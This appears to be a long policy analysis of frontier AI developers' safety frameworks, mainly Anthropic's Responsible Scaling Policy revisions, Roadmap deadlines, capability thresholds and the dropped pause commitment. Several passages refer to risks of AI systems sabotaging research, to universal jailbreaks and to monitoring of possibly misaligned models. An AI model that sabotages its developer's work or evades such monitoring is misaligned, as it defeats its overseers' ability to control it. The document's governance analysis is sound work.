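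It is harder to tell when Anthropic met two more goals. It was to choose and begin some ambitious security projects by 1 April, and recorded this as complete on 2 April. It was to publish policy proposals by 1 July, and declared on 8 July that its Advanced AI Framework fulfilled the goal. It may have finished both before their target dates, but the log entries don't show which day the work was finished.

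The first phase of one security project, a study of how Anthropic would work under extreme security, was due on 15 May. Ten days before the deadline, Anthropic postponed it to 30 September. It said that the same people could do more for safety by working on a broader set of security improvements, and that early discussions had made it doubt whether isolated networks were feasible in the next year or two. In Anthropic's June copy of the Roadmap, the heading gave the new date as 15 September, while the update log gave 30 September. Anthropic corrected the heading in July and called the error a typo, which the log entry supports. In October it reported that it had "broadly achieved" the substance of the goal, but had not concentrated on physical security controls.

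The remaining goal concerned Claude's Constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how it wants its models to behave. The target was 1 October, and Anthropic retired the goal on 19 October with part of the work undone. It had kept the Constitution public and had used interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings) in its alignment assessments. But it had stopped routinely checking samples of its training data against the Constitution, because the checks found nothing that other reviews had missed. Anthropic seems to have stopped because of what it learned, since it would have had the same reason to stop if the checks had been free. It had also tested its alignment arguments less extensively than it had intended, and it gave no reason for this.

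Anthropic had already changed this goal in July. It had originally planned to update the public Constitution within 90 days of "relevant internal updates". The 90 days now start when it deploys a model trained on the new text. Anthropic called the change a clarification, but the change can make the deadline later. The company has retired the rest but still plans to follow the 90-day rule.

Anthropic's next deadline is 15 December 2026, when it is due to publish a policy proposal on embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company. On 15 January 2027, it is due to publish either a proposal on the pace of AI development or an explanation of why there won't be one. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* describes an essay of 30 November in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, discusses both subjects. Anthropic could count the essay towards these goals,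 much as it counted an existing document in July.

### The timing of Risk Reports

Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and the first came out in February 2026. The 186-page second report followed on 14 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). That was ten days before the deadline if the six months began on 24 February, when the new policy took effect. The third is due by 14 February 2027, so Anthropic was not behind schedule at the start of December.

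Five weeks before the August report, Anthropic changed its rules so that a report may describe its models as they stood up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic said this would make it easier to be thorough without adding recent developments at short notice. The August report describes the position on 15 July, the full 30 days earlier, so it did not have to cover Claude Opus 5, which came out later that month. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi writes that such a gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but is now quite long. Anthropic disclosed the change, and a separate rule still requires it to analyse any new public model that is significantly more capable than those it has already assessed.

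A report published on schedule can still contain errors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* says that Anthropic's February report overlooked the platforms on which contractors rate the models' answers. In August, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low". METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research and published two versions of its review in May, because it expected Anthropic to revise the text. Under the schedule, outsiders get a report to examine at least twice a year, and in this case the next report corrected the error.

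### The cases side by side

| Commitment or goal | Due | What happened by early December 2026 | Explanation given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul signatories: publish a safety framework | 10 February 2025 | Soon after the summit, 11 of 20 had published, one of them only a draft | No common explanation |
| xAI: revise its draft framework | 10 May 2025 | Missed; published on 20 August 2025 | None at the time |
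| Anthropic: evaluate every three months | Every three months | Missed by three days in 2024; interval then doubled | Better tests |
| Google DeepMind: implement its first framework | Early 2025 | Met, by its own account | Not needed |
| OpenAI: 20% of its 2023 computing power for superalignment | July 2027 | Team dissolved in May 2024, reportedly without receiving its share | Work spread across other groups |
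| White House commitments | No date | Public evidence for about 53% of indicators by the end of 2024 | Not applicable |
| Roadmap: data retention report | 1 April 2026 | Met on 29 March | Not needed |
| Roadmap: begin security projects | 1 April 2026 | Recorded as complete on 2 April | None |
| Roadmap: policy proposals | 1 July 2026 | Declared complete on 8 July | Existing document fulfilled the goal |
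| Roadmap: first phase of the extreme security study | 15 May 2026 | Postponed to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" | Other security work came first |
| Roadmap: prototype for checking the source of answers | 30 September 2026 | Met | Not needed |
| Roadmap: Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly done; retired on 19 October | Data checks found nothing new; goals under review |
| Roadmap: automated search for ways around safeguards | 1 January 2027 | Met on 6 October 2026 | Not needed |
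| Anthropic: Risk Reports | Every three to six months | Published in February and August 2026; next due by 14 February 2027 | Not needed |

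## Capability thresholds when models approach them

Anyone can tell when a dated promise falls due, but a capability threshold takes effect only once the developer concludes that a model has reached it. The same developer designs the tests, interprets them and announces the result.

### From a test to a declaration

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force from May 2025 to February 2026, testing began with a preliminary check of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one Anthropic had tested fully. The check used the same cutoffs for effective compute and accumulated improvements that Anthropic had used since October 2024. A model below both cutoffs needed no further testing, while a model above either one got a full set of tests, which Anthropic was "ideally" to finish within about a month. Anthropic called measuring effective compute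 an open research question and said it might switch to another metric.

The testers then had to draw out the model's full ability, which is called elicitation. They used versions without safety training, since an attacker might steal the weights or get around the safeguards. They also had to consider the tools, expert prompts and extra training that a realistic attacker could use. The strict minimum was basic fine-tuning, so a team short of time could stop there and get a reassuring result.

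Staff then wrote a Capability Report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, made the final decision. They would "likely" consult experts before deciding high-stakes questions, but could ask for comments on other decisions afterwards. The company told the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors, about a decision to deploy before acting on it, but the policy did not require their approval.

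The rule required Anthropic to treat a model as having crossed a threshold, and to apply stronger safeguards, unless it could show that the model was well short of it. Anthropic expected that it might be unable to rule out a danger for a substantial period, even if it could not show that its models were close to it. But the rule set no deadline for the two executives to concede that they could not show a model was well short of a threshold, so they could always ask for another round of tests.

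Finally, Anthropic had to put the required safeguards in place. If they weren't ready, it would "act promptly" to introduce interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some of the model's answers or storing its weights on an isolated network. It did not specify a deadline in days for doing so. If the interim measures failed, it would withdraw the model or delete the weights. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until it met the security standard. Anthropic expected to need these harsher steps rarely.

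These allowances add up. Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, follows similar rules, and its model becomes dangerous on 1 January through small improvements, just after a full round of tests. The next round starts on 1 July and takes a month. The results are ambiguous, so the executives order another round, which also takes a month. Larkfield declares on 1 September that the model has crossed the threshold, and has interim measures in place by 1 October. By then the model has been dangerous for nine months, and Larkfield hasn't broken any of its rules.

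### The insider exclusion and the first use of ASL-3

When version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, all of Anthropic's models were still at ASL-2, the baseline tier. A model would need ASL-3 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. ASL-3 included a deployment standard to guard against misuse and a security standard to guard against theft of the model's weights.

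The revision amended one footnote to the security standard. The earlier text required Anthropic to defend against all insiders except "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new text excluded all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated ones. Anthropic defined a sophisticated insider as someone who had persistent access to the systems that process model weights, or who could request temporary access. The standard therefore no longer required Anthropic to defend against the employees best placed to steal a model, though it still covered theft by employees without such access.

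On 22 May, eight days later, Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the first time, with the release of Claude Opus 4. It said it was acting as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the weapons threshold, as it had been able to do for earlier models. Anthropic had not established that the model had crossed the threshold, but under its own rule, being unable to rule this out was enough to activate ASL-3.

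The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains the exclusion. Anthropic judged that the weapons danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. They were more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak (a method that defeats a model's safeguards across many requests) than through theft, and few employees could steal the model anyway. The other danger that called for ASL-3 security, sabotage by an AI system doing research, did not generally depend on stolen weights.

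This is a substantive argument about risk, but it has a gap. One employee who stole the weights and posted them online would give an unguarded model to everyone at once, which is the outcome Anthropic was worried about. The timing is also awkward, because Anthropic could have made the same argument in October 2024, when it published its plans for ASL-3 safeguards, but it made the change only when the standard was about to apply. Anthropic disclosed the edit by publishing a redline, a marked-up copy showing what changed. Outsiders don't know whether Anthropic's security on 22 May would have met the standard as it read on 13 May.

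### A research threshold replaced after two weeks

Version 2.2 had two thresholds for AI systems that do AI research. A model would cross the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. It would cross AI R&D-5 if it could dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", the growth in effective compute.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk of the model sabotaging Anthropic's work, as it had promised for any model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy replaced both AI R&D thresholds with a single one, which Anthropic has since reworded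 twice.

| Version | In force from | What counts as crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 (AI R&D-4) | May 2025 | A model can "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic" |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | A model could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost; or AI progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI's help, or Anthropic expects it to be, plausibly because of automated research |
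| 3.4 | July 2026 | As in 3.1, but progress must also be twice the fastest sustained pace seen before AI contributed much to research |

The 2026 threshold is far higher than AI R&D-4. A company could use AI for all its entry-level research and still be far from doubling the pace of progress, because computing power and senior judgement would limit its progress.

Version 3.0 also shifted the burden of proof. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to treat the threshold as crossed unless it could show otherwise, whereas the version 3.0 threshold takes effect when Anthropic determines that a model could produce the acceleration. On 10 February, Anthropic reported that it could barely rule out a crossing, but that difficulty would not trigger anything under the new wording.

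Anthropic had little to gain directly by not declaring AI R&D-4. The threshold required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic had already activated, and a written case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to an acceptable level. The sabotage report supplied much of that case. Version 3.0 keeps a good part of the old duty through a separate threshold for models that could plausibly carry out serious sabotage. Anthropic promises to describe those models' abilities and its monitoring of them in its Risk Reports.

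The next threshold, AI R&D-5, was more demanding because it called for at least ASL-4 security, strong enough to stop theft by a state. A company that had crossed AI R&D-4 would next have had to show that it was well short of AI R&D-5. In version 3.0, Anthropic recommends security of roughly that strength to the whole industry, alongside the pause commitment that it dropped in the same revision. GovAI points out that Anthropic's only remaining unconditional commitment at the research threshold is to pursue the relevant goals in the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which include ambitious security research and comprehensive logs of AI development inside the company.

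Anthropic had complained about subjective assessments before it changed the threshold, which suggests that it had a real measurement problem. But the new threshold did not solve it, and by July Anthropic had written that this one too had "proven difficult to operationalize". Difficulty with measurement explains why a developer would want a different threshold, but not why the new one should be so much higher.

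### Later rewordings

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) settled an ambiguity that readers had noticed in the February wording, which could have meant doubling either researchers' productivity or the pace at which AI improves. Anthropic chose the pace of improvement, which is harder to double because twice the research effort rarely yields twice the progress. In its example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, for a ninefold gain. Doubling that pace means making two years' progress in one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

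Version 3.1 also made the threshold easier to trigger in one respect. Anthropic now only had to "observe or expect" a doubling of the pace, whereas before it had to find that a particular model could cause one.

Version 3.4 dealt with a harder case, in which progress slows for other reasons and AI makes up some of the loss. Suppose that progress without AI falls from ninefold to fourfold a year, and AI raises it to sixteenfold. Sixteenfold is two years of fourfold progress in one, which is double the rate Anthropic would expect without AI, so the threshold is met under version 3.1. It is not met under version 3.4, which also requires progress to reach 81-fold a year, double the earlier ninefold rate. Anthropic reasoned that a trend sustained by AI in this way might simply continue, whereas it wanted the threshold to detect AI progress that feeds on itself. This reason is coherent and would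 apply even if crossing the threshold had no consequences for Anthropic, but the change can only make the threshold harder to reach.

Version 3.3, in May 2026, kept the research threshold and rewrote the one for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Previously, a model crossed that threshold if it could "significantly help" an attacker, such as a moderately resourced team with expert support. The new threshold is harder to cross in one respect, because the model must be able to substitute for a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds, throughout the development and use of a weapon. Two other edits make it easier to cross. The weapon need only threaten harm comparable to COVID-19, whereas the old text required far more damage. Anthropic also now gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of the baseline, so a new model's contribution can be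 measured without subtracting the help attackers already get from models released since then.

According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic presented its change to the CB-2 threshold as a clarification. In its update log, Anthropic says it revised the threshold to fit the danger better, which is more accurate. A model may be able to help an expert long before it can replace one.

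### DeepMind's missing figure

Google DeepMind also has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In version 2.0 of its framework, it described this as "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". Zhu found that version 3.0 changed the phrase to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels in that version.

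The figure was only an example, so DeepMind had never strictly promised to act at a doubling. But if research had doubled in speed and DeepMind still reported no threshold crossing, critics could have cited the figure and asked what "substantially" meant.

The loss of the dates may matter more. Suppose AI advanced by one unit a year from 2020 to 2024, then by one and a half units in 2025 because models had begun to help with research. Doubling the earlier pace would mean two units a year, while doubling the 2025 pace would mean three. "Historical rates" could refer to either pace, and a baseline that keeps including recent years rises with the acceleration it is meant to detect. Anthropic's wording avoids this by comparing progress with a period, real or estimated, in which AI contributed little.

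Zhu counts DeepMind's edit as a weakening and finds that changes to triggers and thresholds repeatedly remove a number. Anthropic's research threshold is a partial exception, because version 3.1 added the limit of five times the cost and the worked example of 81. These give an outsider some basis for disagreeing with Anthropic about whether progress has doubled.

### Declarations that ran ahead of proof

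In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the "High" level in cybersecurity but could not rule it out, so it treated the model as High and applied the safeguards against misuse that this level requires before release.

Six months later, on 7 August, OpenAI announced that it similarly could not rule out that Astra had reached a much more serious level, "Critical". Under a rule like the one in Anthropic's version 2.2, the duty to halt development until OpenAI had specified safeguards would have begun that day. If the duty applies only once a developer finds that the model has reached the level, it began on 1 September, when OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model.

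OpenAI has also kept some freedom over what it does after a declaration. Zhu notes that it may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection.

Anthropic's most recent declaration had less evidence behind it. In early November 2026, the company warned in an amended prospectus for its planned share sale that it might soon meet its research threshold. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, Anthropic had not found that any current model exceeded the threshold. It also admitted that it had not always noticed promptly when its model development sped up, and might fail to notice in future.

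On 10 November Anthropic filed a second amendment stating that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The words "or expect", which Anthropic added in April, make such a finding possible. On 9 November, in the system card (the safety document published with a model) for Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had judged that the model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner observes that both documents can be right, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of Anthropic's research.

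### Do costly consequences discourage a declaration?

One argument against tying severe consequences to capability thresholds is that doing so creates a perverse incentive. If declaring that a model has crossed a threshold means delaying a release or halting training, managers have a reason to test late, stop elicitation early and read ambiguous results as negative. They can do all this without lying, because each step involves judgement. Heavier consequences strengthen the incentive, so a strict policy could produce fewer declarations than a mild one.

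A simple calculation shows when it should apply. Let *x* be a developer's own estimate of the chance that its model has crossed a threshold, and let *D* be the cost of declaring a crossing. Let *H* be what the developer would lose by staying quiet about a model that really had crossed, through accidents, lawsuits and lost trust. A developer that considers only its own interest declares when

*D* ≤ *xH*, or equivalently *x* ≥ *D*/*H*

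Suppose Larkfield puts *H* at $300 million. If its safeguards are ready and declaring costs only $30 million, it will declare at a 10 per cent chance of a crossing and look cautious. If the safeguards are a year away and declaring costs $240 million, it will wait until it is 80 per cent sure. If declaring costs more than $300 million, it will never declare, even though its attitude to risk is the same in all three cases.

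Anthropic in May 2025 and OpenAI in February 2026 both applied stronger safeguards when they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, and Anthropic made its November declaration before it had found that any current model had crossed one. These cases contradict the crude form of the argument, that developers will declare a crossing only when the proof leaves them no choice.

These cases fit the calculation better, because declaring placed a fairly light burden on the developer in all three. Anthropic had been building its ASL-3 safeguards since at least October 2024, and had narrowed the security standard the week before it applied. OpenAI could release a High model as soon as it had protections against misuse. By November 2026, Anthropic's research threshold no longer triggered an unconditional pause or a firm duty to keep out state-backed thieves. Some investors may also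 have welcomed the news that its research was speeding up.

Astra is harder to explain in this way. Critical carried the heaviest consequence in OpenAI's framework, yet OpenAI announced its doubts within a day of reaching them and halted some of its training that summer. One possible reply is that *H* was also unusually large, since a model able to break into well-defended systems could do great harm to a company that had kept quiet about it. Another is that specifying safeguards takes much less work than building them. Even so, the case shows that a severe consequence does not always prevent a declaration.

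A severe consequence can also encourage developers to prepare. A developer that expects to need strong security has a reason to build it early, which lowers *D* when that security is required. Anthropic lists this kind of pressure among its policy's past successes.

The pressure can also affect the wording of a framework instead of test results. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise the policy, including its key commitments. A developer that can do this doesn't need to hide that a model has crossed a threshold, because it can move the threshold first. Anthropic's replacement of AI R&D-4 and DeepMind's removal of its figure are both consistent with this, though neither proves that cost was the motive.

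The known declarations are also a biased sample. They omit cases in which a developer should have declared a crossing but did not, either because it avoided the finding or because it noticed late, as Anthropic admits it has done. Outside testers with access to unreleased models could identify such cases by recording when they first thought a model had crossed a threshold, so that others could compare those dates with the developer's.

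## The pause commitment and the argument for dropping it

A developer has the most to lose from declaring that a model has crossed a threshold if it has promised to pause when its safeguards are not ready. Anthropic made such a promise in September 2023 and withdrew it in February 2026, having never paused under it. The company and its staff explained the decision at length, and outsiders examined their reasons closely.

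### Three versions of the promise

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy, as quoted by thezvi, committed the company to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could scale faster than it could meet the safety requirements for the corresponding AI Safety Level. Under a narrow exception described by GovAI, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely and imminent, and AI could help to prevent it.

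Version 2.0, in October 2024, kept the promise but widened the exception. Anthropic said it might now lower its required safeguards if another developer passed or was about to pass one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protections. The other developer no longer had to be malicious. If Anthropic lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. METR had recommended a similar clause in 2023, provided that any developer using it told its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe.

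In version 3.0, Anthropic turned the stricter safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix describes the situations in which the company still promises to delay.

| | Version 1.0 (September 2023) | Versions 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to February 2026) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Pause if safeguards are not ready | Do not train or deploy without adequate safeguards | No general promise to pause |
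| What changes it | An "extreme emergency" | A rival passes, or is about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic has a clear lead, or all its close rivals can show strong safety measures |
| If Anthropic cannot tell what its rivals are doing | It must pause | It must pause | It need not pause |

GovAI points out that Anthropic reversed its starting point. It used to begin with strong safeguards, which it could lower if rivals did not match them. It now begins with weaker ones, which it will strengthen if rivals do so or if it has a clear lead. The reversal matters most when Anthropic knows too little about its competitors to tell which situation applies, which it admits will often be the case. Its promise would previously have remained in force under that uncertainty, but now Anthropic is free to continue.

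### Risk depends on every developer

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had pressed for it inside Anthropic since February 2025. His and the company's argument starts from the premise that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. Anthropic wrote that its earlier policy had promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever others did, although the total risk from all developers is what matters to the public.

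Suppose, for illustration, that five developers each have an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6 per cent. If one developer pauses and the others carry on as before, the chance falls to 7.8 per cent. But if the pause leads one of the remaining four to double its own risk, the chance goes back up to 9.6 per cent. The fact that risk depends on every developer can therefore justify dropping a pause commitment only if one developer's pause would also make the others more dangerous.

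thezvi objects that the old clause covered cases in which Anthropic would add little to a risk that somebody else had already created. Version 3.0 also lets Anthropic reach a dangerous threshold first, when its own addition could be large. He adds that "reality does not grade on a curve", so matching a careless rival would be no comfort.

If Anthropic considers the industry's risk high and justifies continuing partly by comparison with its rivals, it must publish that comparison in its Risk Report. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. These rules make it harder for Anthropic to use the argument quietly, but they don't set a level of risk at which it must stop.

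### What a lone pause would do

Anthropic argued that a lone pause would make matters worse. If one developer stopped while others trained without strong protections, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The company acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

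Karnofsky went further and rejected the idea that developers face a prisoner's dilemma. He thought at least some companies close to the frontier would see a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. Such a company might not even want a joint pause, in which case a conditional promise to pause would achieve no more than an unconditional one.

GovAI objects that a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and could have prompted action on the coordination problem the company describes. A Risk Report that finds an unacceptable risk and then defends releasing the model would not cause the same reaction.

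Karnofsky replied that a developer can lose confidence that its model is safe long before it can convince anyone that the model is dangerous. He called this a "grey zone". Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the weapons risk was high more than nine months after it activated ASL-3 as a precaution, despite an effort that included a well-resourced randomised trial. Karnofsky expected a company that paused in this position to look alarmist, encourage its competitors and probably help them raise money. He also thought a company would have more influence in asking everyone to slow down if it was in the lead.

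This is a good argument against a trigger that takes effect as soon as a developer becomes unsure, but a weaker one against triggers in general. Anthropic could have promised to pause at a later point, such as when outside experts agreed that a model was dangerous. Karnofsky accepts that pausing alone may turn out to be right, even as a way of sounding the alarm, and has written privately about the circumstances that would call for it. He did not want to commit Anthropic to pausing in those circumstances because he had very little confidence that he could write a good definition of them in advance.

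Anthropic has since slowed down without waiting for its rivals. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that in November 2026 the company suspended the general release of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next model by six weeks. Anthropic evidently did not think it would lose its place at the frontier by waiting six weeks, but it might if it paused for a year. The argument against pausing alone therefore depends on the length of the pause, which the version 1.0 promise did not limit.

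### Safeguards beyond one company's reach

The security that the old policy seemed to require made the length of the pause a serious problem. RAND, an American research institute, grades protection of model weights from SL1 to SL5. In version 3.0, Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 for developers whose models cross its research threshold. According to Karnofsky, RAND considered SL5 impossible at present and thought that reaching it would probably require help from the national security agencies.

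He wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the relevant thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to build defences against state-backed thieves in that time unless Anthropic paused, perhaps for years, or limited its business so severely that it had a similar effect.

A pause commitment is meant for cases where a developer's safeguards aren't ready when they are needed. If developers could always finish their safeguards in time, they would never have to pause. By February 2026, Anthropic expected that it would have to pause because its safeguards would be unfinished, and it removed the commitment.

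Karnofsky answered that impossible targets do not produce better safeguards. He said that Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, which required strong protection against jailbreaks, was hard but achievable, and that the policy helped get researchers, engineers and managers in different departments to work on it together. In his account, staff preparing for ASL-4 could either gamble on long shots or make ordinary security improvements and hope that the requirement stayed far away. He also felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he did not think this had led the company to make unreasonable judgements.

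thezvi doubts that softer goals can do the same work. If Anthropic no longer has to stop when its security is inadequate, he expects it to invest less in security. Karnofsky conceded that this was an open question, although he hoped that embarrassment and poor performance reviews would be enough to make people meet the new goals.

He wanted the change, but his account is specific, and some of it reflects badly on the earlier policy, which he had helped inspire. The account supports giving staff achievable goals with dates, as the Frontier Safety Roadmap does. It doesn't show that a company without the stronger security can safely continue training. Anthropic still needs the argument about careless rivals to support that conclusion.

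### Honesty, imitation and regulation

The remaining argument is that a truthful policy is better than one the company will not follow. GovAI describes three options Anthropic had. It could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise and use the escape clause later, which would give it a reason to argue that its contribution to the risk was small. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and offer other measures instead. GovAI prefers the third option, partly because it already doubted that Anthropic would pause.

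GovAI's objection to the second option also applies to version 3.0. Anthropic can still justify going ahead by arguing that it adds little to the danger, so it still has a motive to reach that conclusion. But the board and the trust must now approve the argument.

GovAI also names promises Anthropic could have made that don't depend on its competitors. It could have guaranteed minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals, or required board approval to deploy models above a stated capability level. A company that finds one promise too burdensome can replace it with a smaller one that still constrains it.

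Even critics who welcomed the honesty worried about how the new version would affect other companies. Many had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and GovAI feared that some would treat the revision as permission to weaken their own pause provisions without adding Risk Reports or anything similar. Karnofsky replied that no frontier developer would make a significant unilateral pause because of such a policy anyway. He argued that a company with little interest in safety would abandon its promise as soon as it became inconvenient, discrediting such policies in general. He preferred an explained revision to a last-minute one, which he thought would do much more to encourage a race to the bottom.

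If developers cannot act alone, the obvious remedy is a law that binds all of them, and GovAI thought Anthropic was doing less to get one than its own argument called for. Version 2.0 required the company to advocate for such a law if it used the escape clause. In version 3.0, the company says it will "strive" to advance its recommendations, partly through policy work. It must give an account of its advocacy only when it cites competitors in a Risk Report to justify a high level of risk.

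Karnofsky regretted the lack of interest in strong regulation but treated it as a fact that Anthropic had to plan around. I.M.J. McInnis, in a reply that thezvi quotes, objected that the leaders of frontier companies help create political will and cannot treat it as something that happens to them. Karnofsky had also observed that governments find it easier to require what companies already do. thezvi used this observation to argue against him, since a company that commits to less leaves less for legislators to copy.

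Anthropic's advocacy has become more ambitious since then, but it has also caused disputes. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi recounts that Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, complained in October 2026 that Anthropic had given Congress a draft bill that would override significant parts of state law. Calvin listed the loss of the pause commitment among his other grievances. The following month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed federal legislation that would include independent audits and speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. He also wanted states to remain free to go further in most areas. His proposal came nine months after Anthropic withdrew its promise, and it meets much of GovAI's objection.

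### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Strictly speaking, Anthropic removed the commitment before it fell due. Nobody has shown that the company trained or released a model when the old text required it to pause. Every version also allowed amendments, and Kaplan denied that the company had made a U-turn.

The escape clause is only a limited defence of dropping the pause commitment. To use the clause in version 2.0, Anthropic would have had to point to a rival that was passing a threshold without equivalent safeguards, acknowledge the overall risk, and campaign for regulation. It did none of this in February 2026. Instead, it relied on its general power to rewrite the policy, which had no such conditions. GovAI is right that the clause made the old promise conditional in principle, but the condition concerned a competitor's actions, and Anthropic did not claim it had been met.

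The harder question is what Anthropic had let people believe. When a critic complained that the first policy did not make clear when the company would pause, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and were in large bold type on the second page. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to change course. Hubinger has since defended his reply by saying that he was describing what the conditions were, and had not claimed that they would never change.

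Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, asked whether Anthropic had used the apparent firmness of its promise to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to strict regulation. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, replied that he thought the policy had played some role in recruitment, though a smaller one than talk of Anthropic not pushing the frontier of AI. He disputed the point about regulation, because the company had hoped governments would turn such promises into law. But he agreed that much of the original text and many employees' statements had presented the commitments as far more ironclad than they proved to be. He called this "pretty poor judgement" and included himself in the criticism. Karnofsky also accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression it had given.

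The dates strengthen the complaint, because for about a year employees could know that the promise was in doubt while outsiders could not. Thomas recalled that staff could read early discussion of something like version 3.0 in January 2025. Anthropic published two more versions of the old policy after that, and version 2.2 still opened by describing the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The early discussion didn't mean the change had been decided, and thezvi reports that the board approved it only shortly before its release.

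Habryka concludes that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold the company to account for having made the promise. thezvi reaches much the same view. Their position is consistent, because the amendment did nothing for any recruit or legislator who had already acted on the pause commitment, regardless of what the policy's text allowed.

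The episode also suggests how hard it is for a developer to amend its framework. Karnofsky described a long and laborious process and rejected the suggestion that Anthropic could revise the policy whenever it liked. The company spent about a year on internal work and then faced heavy public criticism. It was willing to accept both because it expected keeping the old promise to be far worse for it.

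### What version 3.0 still requires

Anthropic did not lower any safeguard it already had. It promises, whatever its competitors do, to maintain protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for chemical and biological weapons. It must keep a Responsible Scaling Officer, let staff report breaches anonymously, and update the board on these complaints every quarter. It may not use non-disparagement agreements to stop employees from raising safety concerns. About once a year, an outside party must review whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. These duties mostly concern process, and GovAI notes it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to meet them.

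The surviving promises to delay are in the appendix on competitors and apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the research threshold. One is a promise to delay while Anthropic has a significant lead. It lasts only as long as Anthropic believes it has that lead, so a company four months ahead of its rivals could be required to pause for less than four months, even if the safety work took longer.

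Anthropic also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have a highly capable model can make a strong argument for safety. It must then match or exceed their efforts before going ahead. This duty does not apply if even one of those competitors is careless or keeps its safety work secret. In a third situation, where a competitor has adopted a better safeguard at a similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to catch up but does not promise to delay.

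None of these promises covers a close race in which at least one rival is careless. The gap is deliberate, because Anthropic expects a lone pause to do harm in such a race, but that may also be when the public most needs somebody to stop. Karnofsky expected the appendix to have fairly small effects, good or bad.

Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July 2026. In version 3.1 it added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases that the appendix does not cover. It called this a clarification, since it had always been free to pause, and the wording does not require it to pause. Version 3.2 did more to limit the company by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 reduced the number of employees who must see the full Risk Reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least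 200 people. None of the four revisions restored the general pause commitment.

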